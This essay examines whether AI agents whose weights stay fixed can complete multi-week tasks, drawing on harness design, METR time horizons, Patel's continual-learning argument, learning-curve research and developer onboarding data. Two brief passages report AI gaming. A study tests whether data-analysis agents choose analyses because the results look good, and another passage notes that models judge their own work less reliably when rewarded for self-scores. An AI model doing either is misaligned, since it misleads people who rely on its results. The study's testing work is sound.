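# On-the-job learning and AI agents' ability to complete multi-week tasks

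## What changes and what stays fixed in a deployed agent

People learn a job partly by doing it. An engineer who joins a software project spends the first days learning how the parts fit together, which documents are out of date and what the reviewer tends to send back, and works faster later as a result. AI agents work differently. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by acting on a computer, for example by reading files, running commands and editing code. The model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training before release. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so an agent a hundred hours into a project runs on the same ones as an agent that has just started.

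Some people infer from this that agents will struggle with projects that take people weeks, because so much of a long project consists of learning how to do it. Others argue that long contexts, notes and saved files can substitute for that learning well enough. Much of the dispute is about which parts of a deployed agent can change through experience, and how.

### The agent loop

Suppose a company asks an agent to move an internal tool from one programming language, Python, to another, TypeScript, a job the company expects would take one engineer three working weeks. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, a description of the computer and the request itself. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model replies with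 either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request that the harness do something, such as list the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole text to the model again. The model may then ask to open one of the listed files. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies without a tool call. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) shows that robots can run on the same loop, with the same stopping rule.

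At each step, the model can use only what training put into its weights and what is in that prompt. Codex keeps its requests stateless, which means the server doesn't keep the conversation between calls and the harness resends the history each time. If every step adds k tokens (pieces of words), then after n steps the harness has sent about k·n(n+1)/2 tokens, which grows with the square of n. Providers reduce the computation by storing results for the unchanged opening of the prompt, and Bolin noted that the computation needed to run the model then grows only linearly. Even so, an agent can refer to an error from ten minutes ago only because the harness has just resent the text that records it.

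The text can grow only until it fills the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can use in one call, counting both the prompt and the reply. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks after every tool result whether the accumulated text has passed a threshold. If it has, the harness performs compaction, which replaces the context with a shorter summary so that the run can continue.

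An agent's performance on a long task depends on the harness as well as the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent as the model and harness together and lists six parts of the harness, including a context manager and a store for the state of the work. Two agents with identical weights can behave quite differently in the third week of a project if only one harness shows the model the right file.

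### What outlasts a step, a session and a model

While a session runs, the growing context can change what the model does. For example, the agent might convert a date field wrongly in the thirtieth file of the migration, see a test fail, and find the correct conversion. The failure and the fix are then in the context, so the model may well get the next date field right the first time. Researchers call this in-context learning, meaning that the contents of the context window change the model's behaviour while its weights stay the same.

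When the session ends, that improvement is lost unless the agent or the harness has written something down. A new session starts with a fresh context and whatever the harness loads into it, which in many harnesses includes instruction files with names such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Some harnesses also keep a memory store, which holds notes, records or skill files outside the weights for later sessions to reload.

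Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, used this forgetting to test whether agents that analyse data pick their analysis because its result looks good. They let an agent finish, reset it, and replayed it from the same prompt on subsamples of the data, counting how often it chose the same analysis. The test would not work on a human analyst, who would remember the first attempt.

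When an agent switches to a new model release, its weights change all at once, while the project's files and notes stay the same. Some of the prompt changes too, because Codex puts model-specific instructions near the front.

| | After one step | After the session ends | After a switch to a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same | Same | New |
| Context | Longer by one action and its result | Gone, unless the harness saved it | Starts again from saved text |
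| Project files | Different if the action edited them | Still there | Still there |
| Memory store | Different only if something wrote to it | Still there | Still there, though the new model may use it differently |

The new weights may make the agent much more capable in general, but they contain no information about this company's migration unless the developer happened to train on records of it.

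### The update rule

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents improve over a sequence of professional assignments, puts all of this into one line. With its stage numbers left out, the rule is

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the weights and s for the stored state, which is everything the agent retains outside the weights: memories, skill files and other saved information. The experience e covers records of actions and their results, along with any feedback. U is whatever procedure turns experience into lasting change, and the primes mark the values afterwards. With frozen weights the rule shrinks to

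U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′)

so that only s can change.

For each request x, the harness builds a context c = B(s, x) from x and the stored state s. The model then picks an action a with probability p(a | c, θ). Past experience is not a separate term in that probability, so it can affect the agent's action only if it was recorded in s, the harness brought the relevant part of s into c, and the model used it. Within one long session, the first two steps are nearly automatic, at least until compaction, because the transcript serves as the stored state and the harness resends it.

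Saved files let an agent continue its work without making it better at that work, a distinction that *Continual Learning Exam* also draws. If the agent has converted 200 files by Friday, Monday's session will find them converted, but their presence does not make the agent any better at converting the 201st. Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience while keeping earlier abilities. The requirement to keep earlier abilities comes from research on neural networks, where work in 1989 showed that training a network on new material could overwrite what it had learned before. In that older literature, continual learning meant changing the weights, θ. For agents, *Continual Learning Exam* counts a change to θ, to the stored state s, or to both. It ran all 17 of its combinations of harness and model with the weights frozen and the stored state kept from task to task. Developers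 can also keep training a model's weights after deployment, but ordinary use of a coding agent does not change them.

### "Multi-week" means human working time

Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the usual measure of task length in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures. In terms of task length t, the curve has the form

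p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The horizon is an average over uneven results. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people timed for the human baseline were also new to the projects, which matters a lot when comparing the horizon with an experienced employee's work.

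A 40-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 40 hours, not to how long the agent runs. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and often write code in one go. METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information, reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The three-week migration is 120 hours of human work at eight hours a day, but an agent that can do it might finish within days.

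Companies have published several such comparisons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, reported in a 2026 guide that one developer used them to move Bun, a widely used software tool, to a new language in less than two weeks, producing a million lines of code. Another developer converted a Python codebase into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Asana, which makes work-management software, reported in *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026) that it replaced an old testing library in two calendar weeks, after expecting to need about five more years at its earlier pace. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) estimated that an OpenAI team had built a product entirely with agents in about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand.

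The human figure in each comparison is the company's own estimate for doing the work by hand, which nobody then did. The two figures may also use different units. The Decoder's *Salesforce claims AI agents cut a 231 day migration to 13* compares 231 days with 13 days, but Salesforce gave the larger figure in person-days, so the size of the saving depends on how many people worked during the 13 days.

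These projects could also be divided among many workers, which METR tries to avoid in its tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share them. Bun had 1,448 files to translate, and agents could work on many of them at once. A migration that would take one engineer three weeks may thus contain many short tasks and a smaller core that is long in METR's sense, where a discovery in one file changes how the others should be handled. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR wondered whether the concept of a time horizon starts to break down altogether once tasks reach several full-time weeks.

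### Day 1 and day 15 of a migration

On day 1, the engineer on the Python migration has the request, the code and the documentation. By day 15, the end of the third working week, the engineer has learned many things that were not explicit in any of them.

Some of these facts are about the code. A Python function will accept any object that has the right methods, and finding out which objects the rest of the program passes to it can require reading the whole codebase. TypeScript requires someone to write those types down, so by day 15 the engineer has had to work them out. Other facts emerge only during the work. Anthropic reports that in the Bun migration, the old language had allowed circular imports between files, and untangling them revealed thousands more errors.

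An engineer also learns facts about the company. Asana found that some of its recently written internal guidance still recommended the library it was removing, that one automatic check occasionally took more than ten minutes, and that an even older, forgotten testing framework was still in parts of the code. By the third week, an engineer would know to distrust the guidance and plan around the slow check, and would know which changes the reviewer accepts without comment. They would also translate a typical file faster, though they might find it hard to explain how.

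An agent with frozen weights must get all of this from s or rediscover it. The Bun project kept a rulebook for translation. When reviewing agents caught the same mistake in file after file, the developer added a sentence to the rulebook and had the agents regenerate the affected files. The TypeScript project is a clearer example of the update rule. Its developer ran the entire migration, revised the rules and workflow based on the results, threw away the translated code and ran the migration again, keeping only the third run's output. The improved s carried over from one run to the next. A person did a good part of the updating, though, so the project is better evidence of what stored state can carry than of whether agents can write it themselves.

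Migrations are also a relatively easy case, because the old code serves as a specification, tests often exist to catch errors, and most of what a newcomer needs is in the files. That may explain why Asana got its best results from a five-sentence prompt, and why having the agent keep a running notes file was among the additions that mostly made things worse. Asana published no measurements of that comparison, so it is weak evidence against notes in general. OpenAI reports that an engineer on the same project checked progress twice a day and reviewed every proposed change. That engineer could use what they learned in the first week during the second without anyone writing it down.

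## The argument that long projects require learning on the job

The best-known argument that fixed weights will hold agents back comes from *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, a June 2025 essay by Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Patel later described as AI that could automate about 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him on the podcast some months later, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Patel has since moved his forecasts earlier, but his argument can be judged separately from them.

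### Patel's June 2025 essay

Patel thinks workers are useful mainly because they build up context, work out why something failed and pick up small improvements with practice, and only secondarily because of their raw intelligence. His example is the people who edit his podcast, who became very good by noticing many small things about what he likes and what the audience responds to.

He argues that models don't improve like this. He had spent probably more than a hundred hours building tools with them to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and co-write essays. These are short tasks with text in and text out, where language models ought to be at their best, but he rated the results five out of ten. He couldn't raise that score over the following months by giving feedback, as he could have with an employee. He describes a partial exception. When he co-writes an essay with a model, its early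 suggestions are bad, but its next one can be good after he rewrites a whole paragraph and shows it his version. This is in-context learning, and he loses the benefit when the session ends.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that prompts and summaries cannot replace this kind of improvement. Patel imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after their first mistake and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next student reads the instructions, tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice and fails, and the teacher refines the instructions for the student after that. No child would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became, and Patel thinks that users who keep revising a prompt are teaching in the same way. He found a similar problem with compaction. After summarizing a session, Claude Code would often undo an improvement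 that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to work even less well outside software, where less of the job is text.

Patel also considered reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the actions that earned a reward more likely. He wrote that his editors would never have become so good if someone had needed to build a custom training environment for each part of their work. A smarter model might create such practice for itself, but he thought this sounded really hard.

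He concluded that models would do many subtasks fairly well but still not work as employees. He thought that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away.

That conclusion is about whole jobs. Patel separately considered a week-long project, doing a small business's taxes, which includes chasing receipts, emailing people for invoices and filing the form. He doubted that agents would manage this soon because they are hard to train for it. An agent has to work for hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, which slows training, and developers have little recorded computer use to train on. His even-odds date for an agent doing the taxes was still four years earlier than his even-odds date for AI that learns on the job as a person does. So even in June 2025, he expected agents to finish at least one kind of week-long project without human-like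 learning.

### What the spending on skills shows

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* adds an argument about how AI companies spend their money. The companies pay suppliers to build RL environments, practice settings that teach a model to use a web browser, say, or to build financial models in Excel. Beren Millidge, a researcher Patel quotes, estimates that spending on experts who write questions and example answers is in the billions of dollars. People don't need a special training phase for every program they might use. Patel reasons that either models will soon learn such skills on the job, in which case the spending is pointless, or they won't, in which case AGI is not close.

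Patel illustrates this with a conversation at a dinner. A biologist said that her work had recently involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that a model would be easy to train for it. Patel thinks this misses what makes the biologist valuable. It isn't worth building a training pipeline for the way one lab prepares its slides, and then another for that lab's next small task, when a person can learn both from feedback.

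The spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests, because training a skill once can be cheaper than learning it repeatedly. Suppose that teaching a skill in training costs T, that learning it on the job costs c each time, and that N deployments need it. Training is cheaper whenever

T < c·N

and for a skill like using a browser, N is enormous. A company would then pay for the training even if its model could learn perfectly well at work. Patel anticipates this objection and accepts it for browsers and terminals. His answer is that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company, for which N is small. That seems right, but it means that spending on browsers and Excel is poor evidence about whether models can learn the company-specific part.

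Patel also points out that a company would not need to teach its models to make consultants' slides if it hoped to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve on-the-job learning. But such a company might still want consultants as customers in the meantime.

### A strong claim and a weak claim

People cite this argument for either of two claims. The strong claim is that an agent that does not learn as people do cannot complete multi-week tasks. The weak claim is only that agents fall further behind people as tasks get longer, because people learn more along the way. Patel's premises support the weak claim fairly directly. The strong claim also needs the premise that a multi-week task requires more learning than an agent can get from its context window and saved files.

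The strong claim would be false if agents with frozen weights regularly completed such tasks, provided that the work was not just many short tasks done in parallel and that no person did the learning for them. In software, agents can already complete week-long tasks and large migrations that come close to meeting this test. The Bun and TypeScript migrations are not quite conclusive, because a developer revised the rules while they were under way. The strong claim seems likely to be false for software, but there is much less evidence about work like video editing.

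The weak claim is harder to test, because success rates would fall with task length even if learning played no part. Imagine an agent that makes a fatal mistake at a constant rate per hour of human work, and that has a 50% chance of completing a task of length h. Its chance on a task of length t is then

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If h is 40 hours, the agent completes a 120-hour task one time in eight. A person with the same constant error rate would succeed equally often. Learning gives the person an advantage only if their error rate falls more than the agent's over the three weeks. Testing the weak claim therefore requires following people and agents through the same long projects. The weak claim would be wrong if the agents' errors and delays fell as steeply as the people's between the first week and the third.

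### Whether agents fail for other reasons

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the June essay that something other than learning on the job limits AI on most useful tasks. He agreed that such learning is very useful and doubted that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. But in software, agents at the time could not match people given three hours for a task, typically because they worked badly as agents or got confused. An agent's lack of what an employee learns over six months can't explain much of its failure on a three-hour task.

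Progress since then fits Greenblatt's view. Agents have gone from completing tasks of a few hours to completing tasks of about a week, even though ordinary use still doesn't change their weights. If the lack of learning had been the main obstacle in 2025, new models with the same limitation should not have improved so much. However, harnesses also improved over the same period, so better notes and summaries may explain some of the progress. Confusion may also have been the main problem on three-hour tasks, while the lack of learning will be the main problem on three-week tasks. One sign of this would be new models that kept improving on short tasks but stopped improving on long ones.

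Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar argument in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. He said that when people complain about Claude Code, the model's not having worked at their company for a year is not one of their main complaints. Patel answered that a codebase serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei replied that this supported his point, since the model reads the codebase and gets knowledge that an engineer might take six months to learn. If both are right, the argument that long projects require learning on the job applies mainly to jobs in which the important knowledge is not already in files.

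Complaints are also unreliable evidence, especially when the company selling the product reports them. Patel cited a study from the previous year in which experienced developers working in codebases they knew well felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive.

### Whether simple fine-tuning would be enough

Greenblatt also thought that Patel was wrong to treat RL as fundamentally unlike human learning. His best guess was that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly, either from a colleague's comment or by checking for themselves, and then adjusting. A training loop could do the same. Current models judge their own work less reliably than people do, particularly once training rewards them for scoring well by their own judgement, and they learn less from each example. Greenblatt considered these differences of degree and thought that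 models were improving on both.

Greenblatt expected that simple fine-tuning (further training of the weights on examples), combined with a bit of RL, would work for Patel's podcast tasks. Companies just hadn't made this an easy-to-use feature. Patel could test this prediction by training a model on several months of his corrections and comparing its clips with those of an editor who had worked for him for the same length of time. Greenblatt would be wrong about these tasks if the editor kept improving and the model did not. In the February interview, Patel rated models at perhaps seven out of ten for picking clips, up from five the previous June, but he still had no way to help them improve as he could with an employee.

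Patel gave a fuller answer later in 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He argued that a single session may contain more than enough for a person to learn from but still too little to train a better model. The products that do learn from use have had to learn the same thing across millions of users. If he is right, fine-tuning may work for an editing job that lasts for years but help little with a three-week project, which could end before there is enough data.

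### Whether AI has to learn as people do

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Patel is applying the wrong standard. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (August 2025), he compared AI companies to engineers who have stopped trying to build a bird and are trying to get from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to a 737 as fast as they can. He argued that language models will not learn continually the way humans do, but that systems built from them will still learn continually.

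Lambert thought Patel had described "a systems problem rather than a learning problem", because nobody gives models the context an employee has. He didn't know anyone who had thoroughly put the relevant context of their job into a form a model could easily read. Everything he had written for Interconnects came to only 500,000 tokens by one model's estimate and would have fit into an existing context window, but he had never tried putting it there. He conceded that language models in their current form were "hopeless" at continual learning without memory features.

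The aeroplane comparison is a good reason not to insist on human methods, but it doesn't show that the substitute works. That depends on whether the records contain what people learn on the job. Patel's editors learned partly by noticing things that nobody had written down. Recordings might capture some of these things, but Patel estimates that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, so six months of an editor's work would far exceed a million-token window.

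Patel's saxophone analogy is imperfect because each new student is a beginner, whereas each new session starts with everything the model learned in training. For many projects, a closer comparison would be an accomplished saxophonist who joins the same band every night with no memory of the night before. Notes about the set list and the singer's habits would help this player a great deal, but they couldn't supply a technique the player had never practised. The analogy therefore fits acquired skill, which improves with practice and which people can't fully write down, much better than it fits acquired context. Much of what Asana's engineers discovered during their migration was context, such as which internal guidance was out of date.

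Lambert would be wrong if an agent had the full written record of a job, could use all of it, and still did clearly worse than a person who had done the job for six months. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) also object that it is incomplete to treat continual learning as a matter of managing context and avoiding forgetting. They think continual learning is fundamentally about becoming more competent as the world changes.

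Lambert quotes François Chollet, another AI researcher, who asked Patel how adapting to a new task differs from learning on the fly. Anyone who defends the strong claim needs to answer this, because if finishing a three-week project automatically counts as having learned like a person, no agent could prove the claim wrong.

### Whether training can teach a model to learn

Amodei interprets the spending on RL environments differently from Patel. He said that Anthropic's goal is not to cover every skill, and he compared RL with the early history of language models. GPT-1 learned from a fairly narrow collection of literary text and generalised poorly. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could, for example, work out a rough relationship between house sizes and prices in a list it had never seen, then continue the list. Amodei expects broad RL training to generalise in a similar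 way. He said in-context learning is like human on-the-job learning, but a little weaker and shorter-term.

A commenter on the December essay applied this to agents, suggesting that with enough variety in training, an agent might be able to enter an unfamiliar situation and figure it out as it goes, taking notes for itself. This is plausible because trying things, checking the results and recording what worked are useful in nearly every practice environment, while a fact about one environment is useless in the next. Training would therefore strengthen those habits in the weights, and the agent could use them at work without further changes to the weights.

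Patel regards this as an open empirical question but has doubts. Training works best when developers can run thousands of attempts from the same starting point, which they can do with a copy of a codebase but not with a court case or an election. Amodei had mentioned that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks may not carry over to long tasks, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He adds that whatever an agent learns in context is lost unless it gets back into the weights. This is a serious problem for a company that wants its model to improve from millions of deployments, but it matters less for a single three-week project, where the learning only has to last three weeks.

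The commenter also suggested that thousands of copies of a model could gather experience for a shared training run, and so learn new jobs faster than people do even if the model needed a thousand times as much data. The commenter made an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. The same problem applies, to a lesser degree, to learning the peculiarities of one company's codebase.

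To test whether broad training teaches models how to learn, researchers could freeze the weights of models with more and less varied training and give them long projects in a field new to both groups. If the more broadly trained models started out better but improved no faster during the project, broad training would have taught them more skills without making them better learners. If they also improved faster, Patel would be wrong that models cannot learn at work, and the remaining question would be how long they could keep what they had learned.

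## How fast people become productive in new jobs and projects

The disadvantage of an agent that doesn't learn on the job depends on how quickly people do. Over a three-week project, such an agent would fall only slightly behind a new employee who took a year to become noticeably better, but much further behind one who made most of their improvement in the first two weeks. Psychologists have fitted curves to people's improvement with practice in the laboratory for about a century, and economists and software researchers have since measured improvement in real jobs.

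### The power law and the exponential

In a typical laboratory study, a person repeats a small task many times and gets faster at it. For a long time, the standard description was a power law,

T(N) = A + B·N^(−α)

where T(N) is the time the person takes on attempt N. A is the time they would approach with unlimited practice, B is the extra time they need on the first attempt, and α sets how quickly practice removes that extra time. If α is 0.5, the extra time halves by the 4th attempt, halves again by the 16th and again by the 64th. Each halving takes more practice than the one before, but the improvement never quite stops.

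The main rival is an exponential,

T(N) = A + B·e^(−αN)

in which A means the same, B is the extra time before any practice, and α is roughly the share of the remaining extra time that each attempt removes. Every halving now takes the same number of attempts. Someone who halves the extra time in ten attempts will have removed three-quarters of it after twenty, and after sixty will have almost nothing left to gain.

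Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom argued for the power law in 1981, showing that it fitted practice data from a wide variety of tasks. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort objected in 2000 that this evidence came from averages over many people. They fitted power and exponential curves to 7,910 learning series from 475 people, and the exponential fitted better in every unaveraged data set.

Averaging can produce a power law that nobody follows. Suppose that each person's remaining gap shrinks as e^(−rt), where t is time, but that some people learn faster than others, so r varies. If r follows a gamma distribution (a common skewed bell shape) with shape a and rate b, the average gap across everyone is

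(1 + t/b)^(−a)

which is a power law. The fast learners finish early, and the average then falls slowly because only the slow learners are still improving.

Evans, Brown and colleagues, in *Refining the Law of Practice*, accept that criticism but think the plain exponential is also too simple. Both curves assume that people improve fastest at the very start, and some people clearly don't. A delayed exponential, which has a slow start before the rapid gains, fitted best in most of the kinds of task the paper examined. A similar delay seems likely in office jobs, where newcomers may spend their first days waiting for accounts and permissions.

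### A new hire who starts at 30%

For a job, it is easier to write the exponential in terms of productivity. If a new hire starts at a fraction p of full productivity, then after t months they are working at

P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)·e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the time constant, the time it takes to close about 63% of the gap. Suppose p is 30% and τ is two months. The work the new hire has done by time t, measured in months of a fully productive person's work, is the area under the curve:

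W(t) = t − 1.4·(1 − e^(−t/2))

| Period (four-week months) | Work done | Share of a fully productive person's output |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 0.34 weeks | 34% |
| Month 1 | 0.45 months | 45% |
| Month 6 | 0.95 months | 95% |
| Months 1 to 6 together | 4.67 months | 78% |

A new hire loses at most 1.4 months of work to ramping up, however long they stay. That loss is small over a career but very large compared with a one-month task. Setting W(t) to 1 shows that the new hire needs about 1.84 months to finish what a fully productive colleague would finish in one. They are still at only 72% of full productivity on the day they finish, and the ramp-up accounts for about 46% of the time they spend. METR found a gap of this kind when it compared contractors with the maintainers of the same project.

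Someone who stayed at 30% of full productivity would need 3.3 months for the same task, so learning saves the new hire about a month and a half. A worker who never learned could match the new hire on the one-month task by working at a constant 54% of full productivity, but would need about 81% on a task that takes a fully productive person six months. These figures illustrate the weak claim that the longer the task, the better a worker has to be at the start to make up for not learning.

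The calculation treats a slow worker as someone who only needs more time. But a newcomer can also make a bad decision in week one that nobody discovers until week three, and the curve doesn't account for such mistakes.

### What windscreen installers show

*Tenure and Output* (Shaw and Lazear, 2007) supports the two-month time constant. It studied Safelite, an American company whose employees drove to customers and replaced their car windscreens. Each installer mostly worked alone and Safelite logged every installation, so output was unusually easy to measure. The study followed 1,225 new installers from their first month, for up to 19 months between January 1994 and July 1995.

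Their main result is that output was 53% higher after a year than at the start. Among installers hired on hourly pay, output in the first month was about 42% below its level a year later. The shortfall was about 24% in the second month, 15% in the third and 9% in the fourth. It shrank by roughly two-fifths each month, as it would in an exponential with a time constant of two months. These installers started closer to 60% of full productivity than to 30%, though, as one might expect in a fairly simple job.

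Some of the rise in output may have come from greater effort. Safelite was switching its workers from hourly pay to pay per windscreen during the study. Installers hired on the new terms started closer to their later output, about 36% below it, and closed most of the gap by the second month. Shaw and Lazear point out that new hires might also work harder once they see how much more established installers earn. Output peaked in the second year and then declined, which Shaw and Lazear attribute mainly to boredom.

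Shaw and Lazear had each installer's record, so they could separate learning from selection by comparing each installer with the same installer earlier on. Comparing all installers in their first month with all those in their twelfth mixes the two, because weak installers quit or get fired and only better ones remain by month twelve. That comparison made the early part of the curve more than 50% steeper. Installers who left within six months had started about a third below those who stayed, and they improved more slowly too.

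So part of the apparent improvement in a job comes from the employer keeping the people who were good at it. Managers who remember how much their staff improved are probably remembering those who stayed. Even the corrected curve covers workers only while they were at Safelite, so it provides little evidence of how those who left would have done later.

The economist Andrew Weiss found a similar pattern among newly hired production workers, whose output rose a lot in the first few months and did not noticeably improve after six months.

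### Skilled jobs take longer

Shaw and Lazear expected more complex jobs to have longer learning curves, and managers agree. *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience* (Caplin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 2,747 Danish firms about the most common occupation at each. The survey asked how long it would take before more time at the firm stopped making a meaningful difference for a new employee aged 35 or over with no relevant experience.

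About half the firms answered one year, and 10% answered five years or more. The average was 2.2 years overall, 1.5 for unskilled manual work and 2.9 for jobs that require a high level of knowledge. One year was the shortest time the questions could record for an inexperienced worker, so a job that people master in three months counts as a one-year job.

Even people with at least ten years of relevant experience still needed 0.7 years on average to reach full productivity at a new firm, and 1.1 years in jobs that took a beginner five years or more. General ability and a long career evidently don't supply everything a firm's own employees know, which gives Patel some support. These figures are managers' judgements, not measurements of output, although Caplin and colleagues checked the firms' answers about wages and occupations against official records and they matched well.

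The time to full productivity is much longer than the time constant. If "full" means 95%, a worker who starts at 30% gets there after about 2.6 time constants, so 2.9 years corresponds to a time constant of roughly 13 months. On that curve, a new hire's productivity rises only from 30% to about 35% in the first month. A task that takes a fully productive worker one month would take the new hire 2.7 months, or 3.3 if they learned nothing.

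Slow learning therefore makes experienced employees much harder for agents to match, because those employees bring years of learning to the task. It also makes newcomers easier to match, because they do very little of that learning during the task itself. For a project of a few weeks, an agent mainly needs a substitute for what people learn in days or weeks, plus a good starting point.

### Software developers and harder tasks

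*Developer Fluency* (Zhou and Mockus, 2010) measured how the number of tasks software developers completed per month changed as they spent longer on a project. The number levelled off within a few months in three small and medium-sized projects, but took up to 12 months to level off in a large one.

The count is misleading, however, because teams give newcomers easier work. When Zhou and Mockus adjusted for task difficulty, productivity did not level off during the three years they measured, because developers kept moving on to harder tasks even when they didn't complete more of them. Green and Jaspan, who study developer productivity at Google, also note that developers early in their careers typically get different tasks from their senior colleagues. Harder assignments can therefore hide learning, whereas the departure of weak staff makes it look faster than it is.

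The choice of measure matters for the same reason. In *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues studied eight large Microsoft product groups with several thousand developers. They timed how long new hires took to match the median existing employee in how often they submitted code, how many lines they changed and how many files they changed. New hires caught up on submissions first and on files last, with files taking roughly twice as long as submissions. Microsoft kept the number of months confidential. Files probably took longest because changing many of them requires understanding how they fit together. A three-week migration consists largely of such changes.

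New hires who submitted their first code sooner were not reliably quicker to reach their colleagues' productivity afterwards. Developers hired at middle and senior levels took about 22% longer than entry-level hires to match their colleagues in files changed per month. This appears to contradict the Danish managers, but the senior hires may have had harder assignments, which a count of files changed would not reflect.

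Rastogi and colleagues also surveyed 411 developers who had been at Microsoft for between 6 and 13 months. Of the 405 who answered a question about missing project documentation, 267 said it had delayed their first submission. Some complained that the documents they found were scattered or out of date. An agent would have the same problem, and unlike a new hire, it might have no colleague to ask.

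### Whether AI tools shorten onboarding

DX, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, tracks how many days new developers take to reach their tenth merged pull request (a code change that the team has accepted). DX's *AI cuts onboarding time in half for new hires in the enterprise* (2025) reported that new hires at six multinational companies took 49 days if they used AI daily and 91 if they did not use it. Reock (2026), in *Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI*, found that the average for new developers who used AI daily, in a random sample of 400 companies, had fallen from 39 days in late 2025 to 33.

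Almost the whole difference in onboarding time in the 2025 figures could come from daily AI users merging more requests per week throughout, without learning a new codebase any faster than non-users. DX also reported that after onboarding, daily users went on merging 1.3 requests a week, while non-users merged 0.65. At those steady rates, ten requests would take daily users about 54 days and non-users about 108 days.

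Daily users also chose to use AI, or worked in teams that encouraged it, and may have been faster anyway. DX (2026) found 2.4 requests a week for daily users and 1.5 for non-users, but when it followed developers for more than a year as AI use grew, throughput rose by only 10–15%. A company could get better evidence by giving randomly chosen new hires access to AI for their first three months, then having all the new hires work without it on the same unfamiliar part of the code.

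Reock says the fall has continued because newcomers now ask AI about the codebase and the reasons for its design, so they spend less time figuring things out. He cautions that the measure doesn't capture the quality of the changes, the rework they cause or how well the new hires understand the system. If he is right about the cause, the fall supports Amodei's point about codebases, at least for what newcomers learn in their first weeks.

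### Brooks's law

New hires also take up their colleagues' time while they learn the job. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. One reason is that newcomers contribute little at first, and the people who know the project have to stop working on it to train them. Another is that each extra person adds lines of communication. A team of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs who may need to coordinate, so going from five people to six raises the number of pairs from 10 to 15.

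The new hire from the earlier calculation can illustrate the training cost. Suppose that in the beginning they take up half of one colleague's time, and that this falls with the same two-month time constant. The net addition to the team's output is

1 − 0.7·e^(−t/2) − 0.5·e^(−t/2) = 1 − 1.2·e^(−t/2)

which is −20% on the first day. It becomes positive after about a week and a half, but the team does not recover what it has lost until about the end of the third week. If the project had three weeks left, hiring this person would have achieved nothing, even before counting the extra coordination.

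The half-time figure is only an assumption. But the developers Rastogi et al. surveyed generally said that having a mentor and asking questions helped them become productive faster, and both take a colleague's time. They also said that recent hires helped them most, perhaps because those colleagues still remembered what had been confusing.

AI tools may save colleagues time by answering questions they would otherwise have to answer, but they can also create more work for them. *Balancing AI tensions*, from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, describes how developers can use AI to produce very large changes quickly while a colleague still has to check every line by hand. A new hire needs less help as they learn, and in the example this help takes one month of a colleague's time in total, however long the project lasts. An agent that needed the same corrections in every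 session would keep taking up a reviewer's time at the same rate. If that were a quarter of each week, the total would pass one month after four months.

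## Time-horizon baselines set by people new to the project

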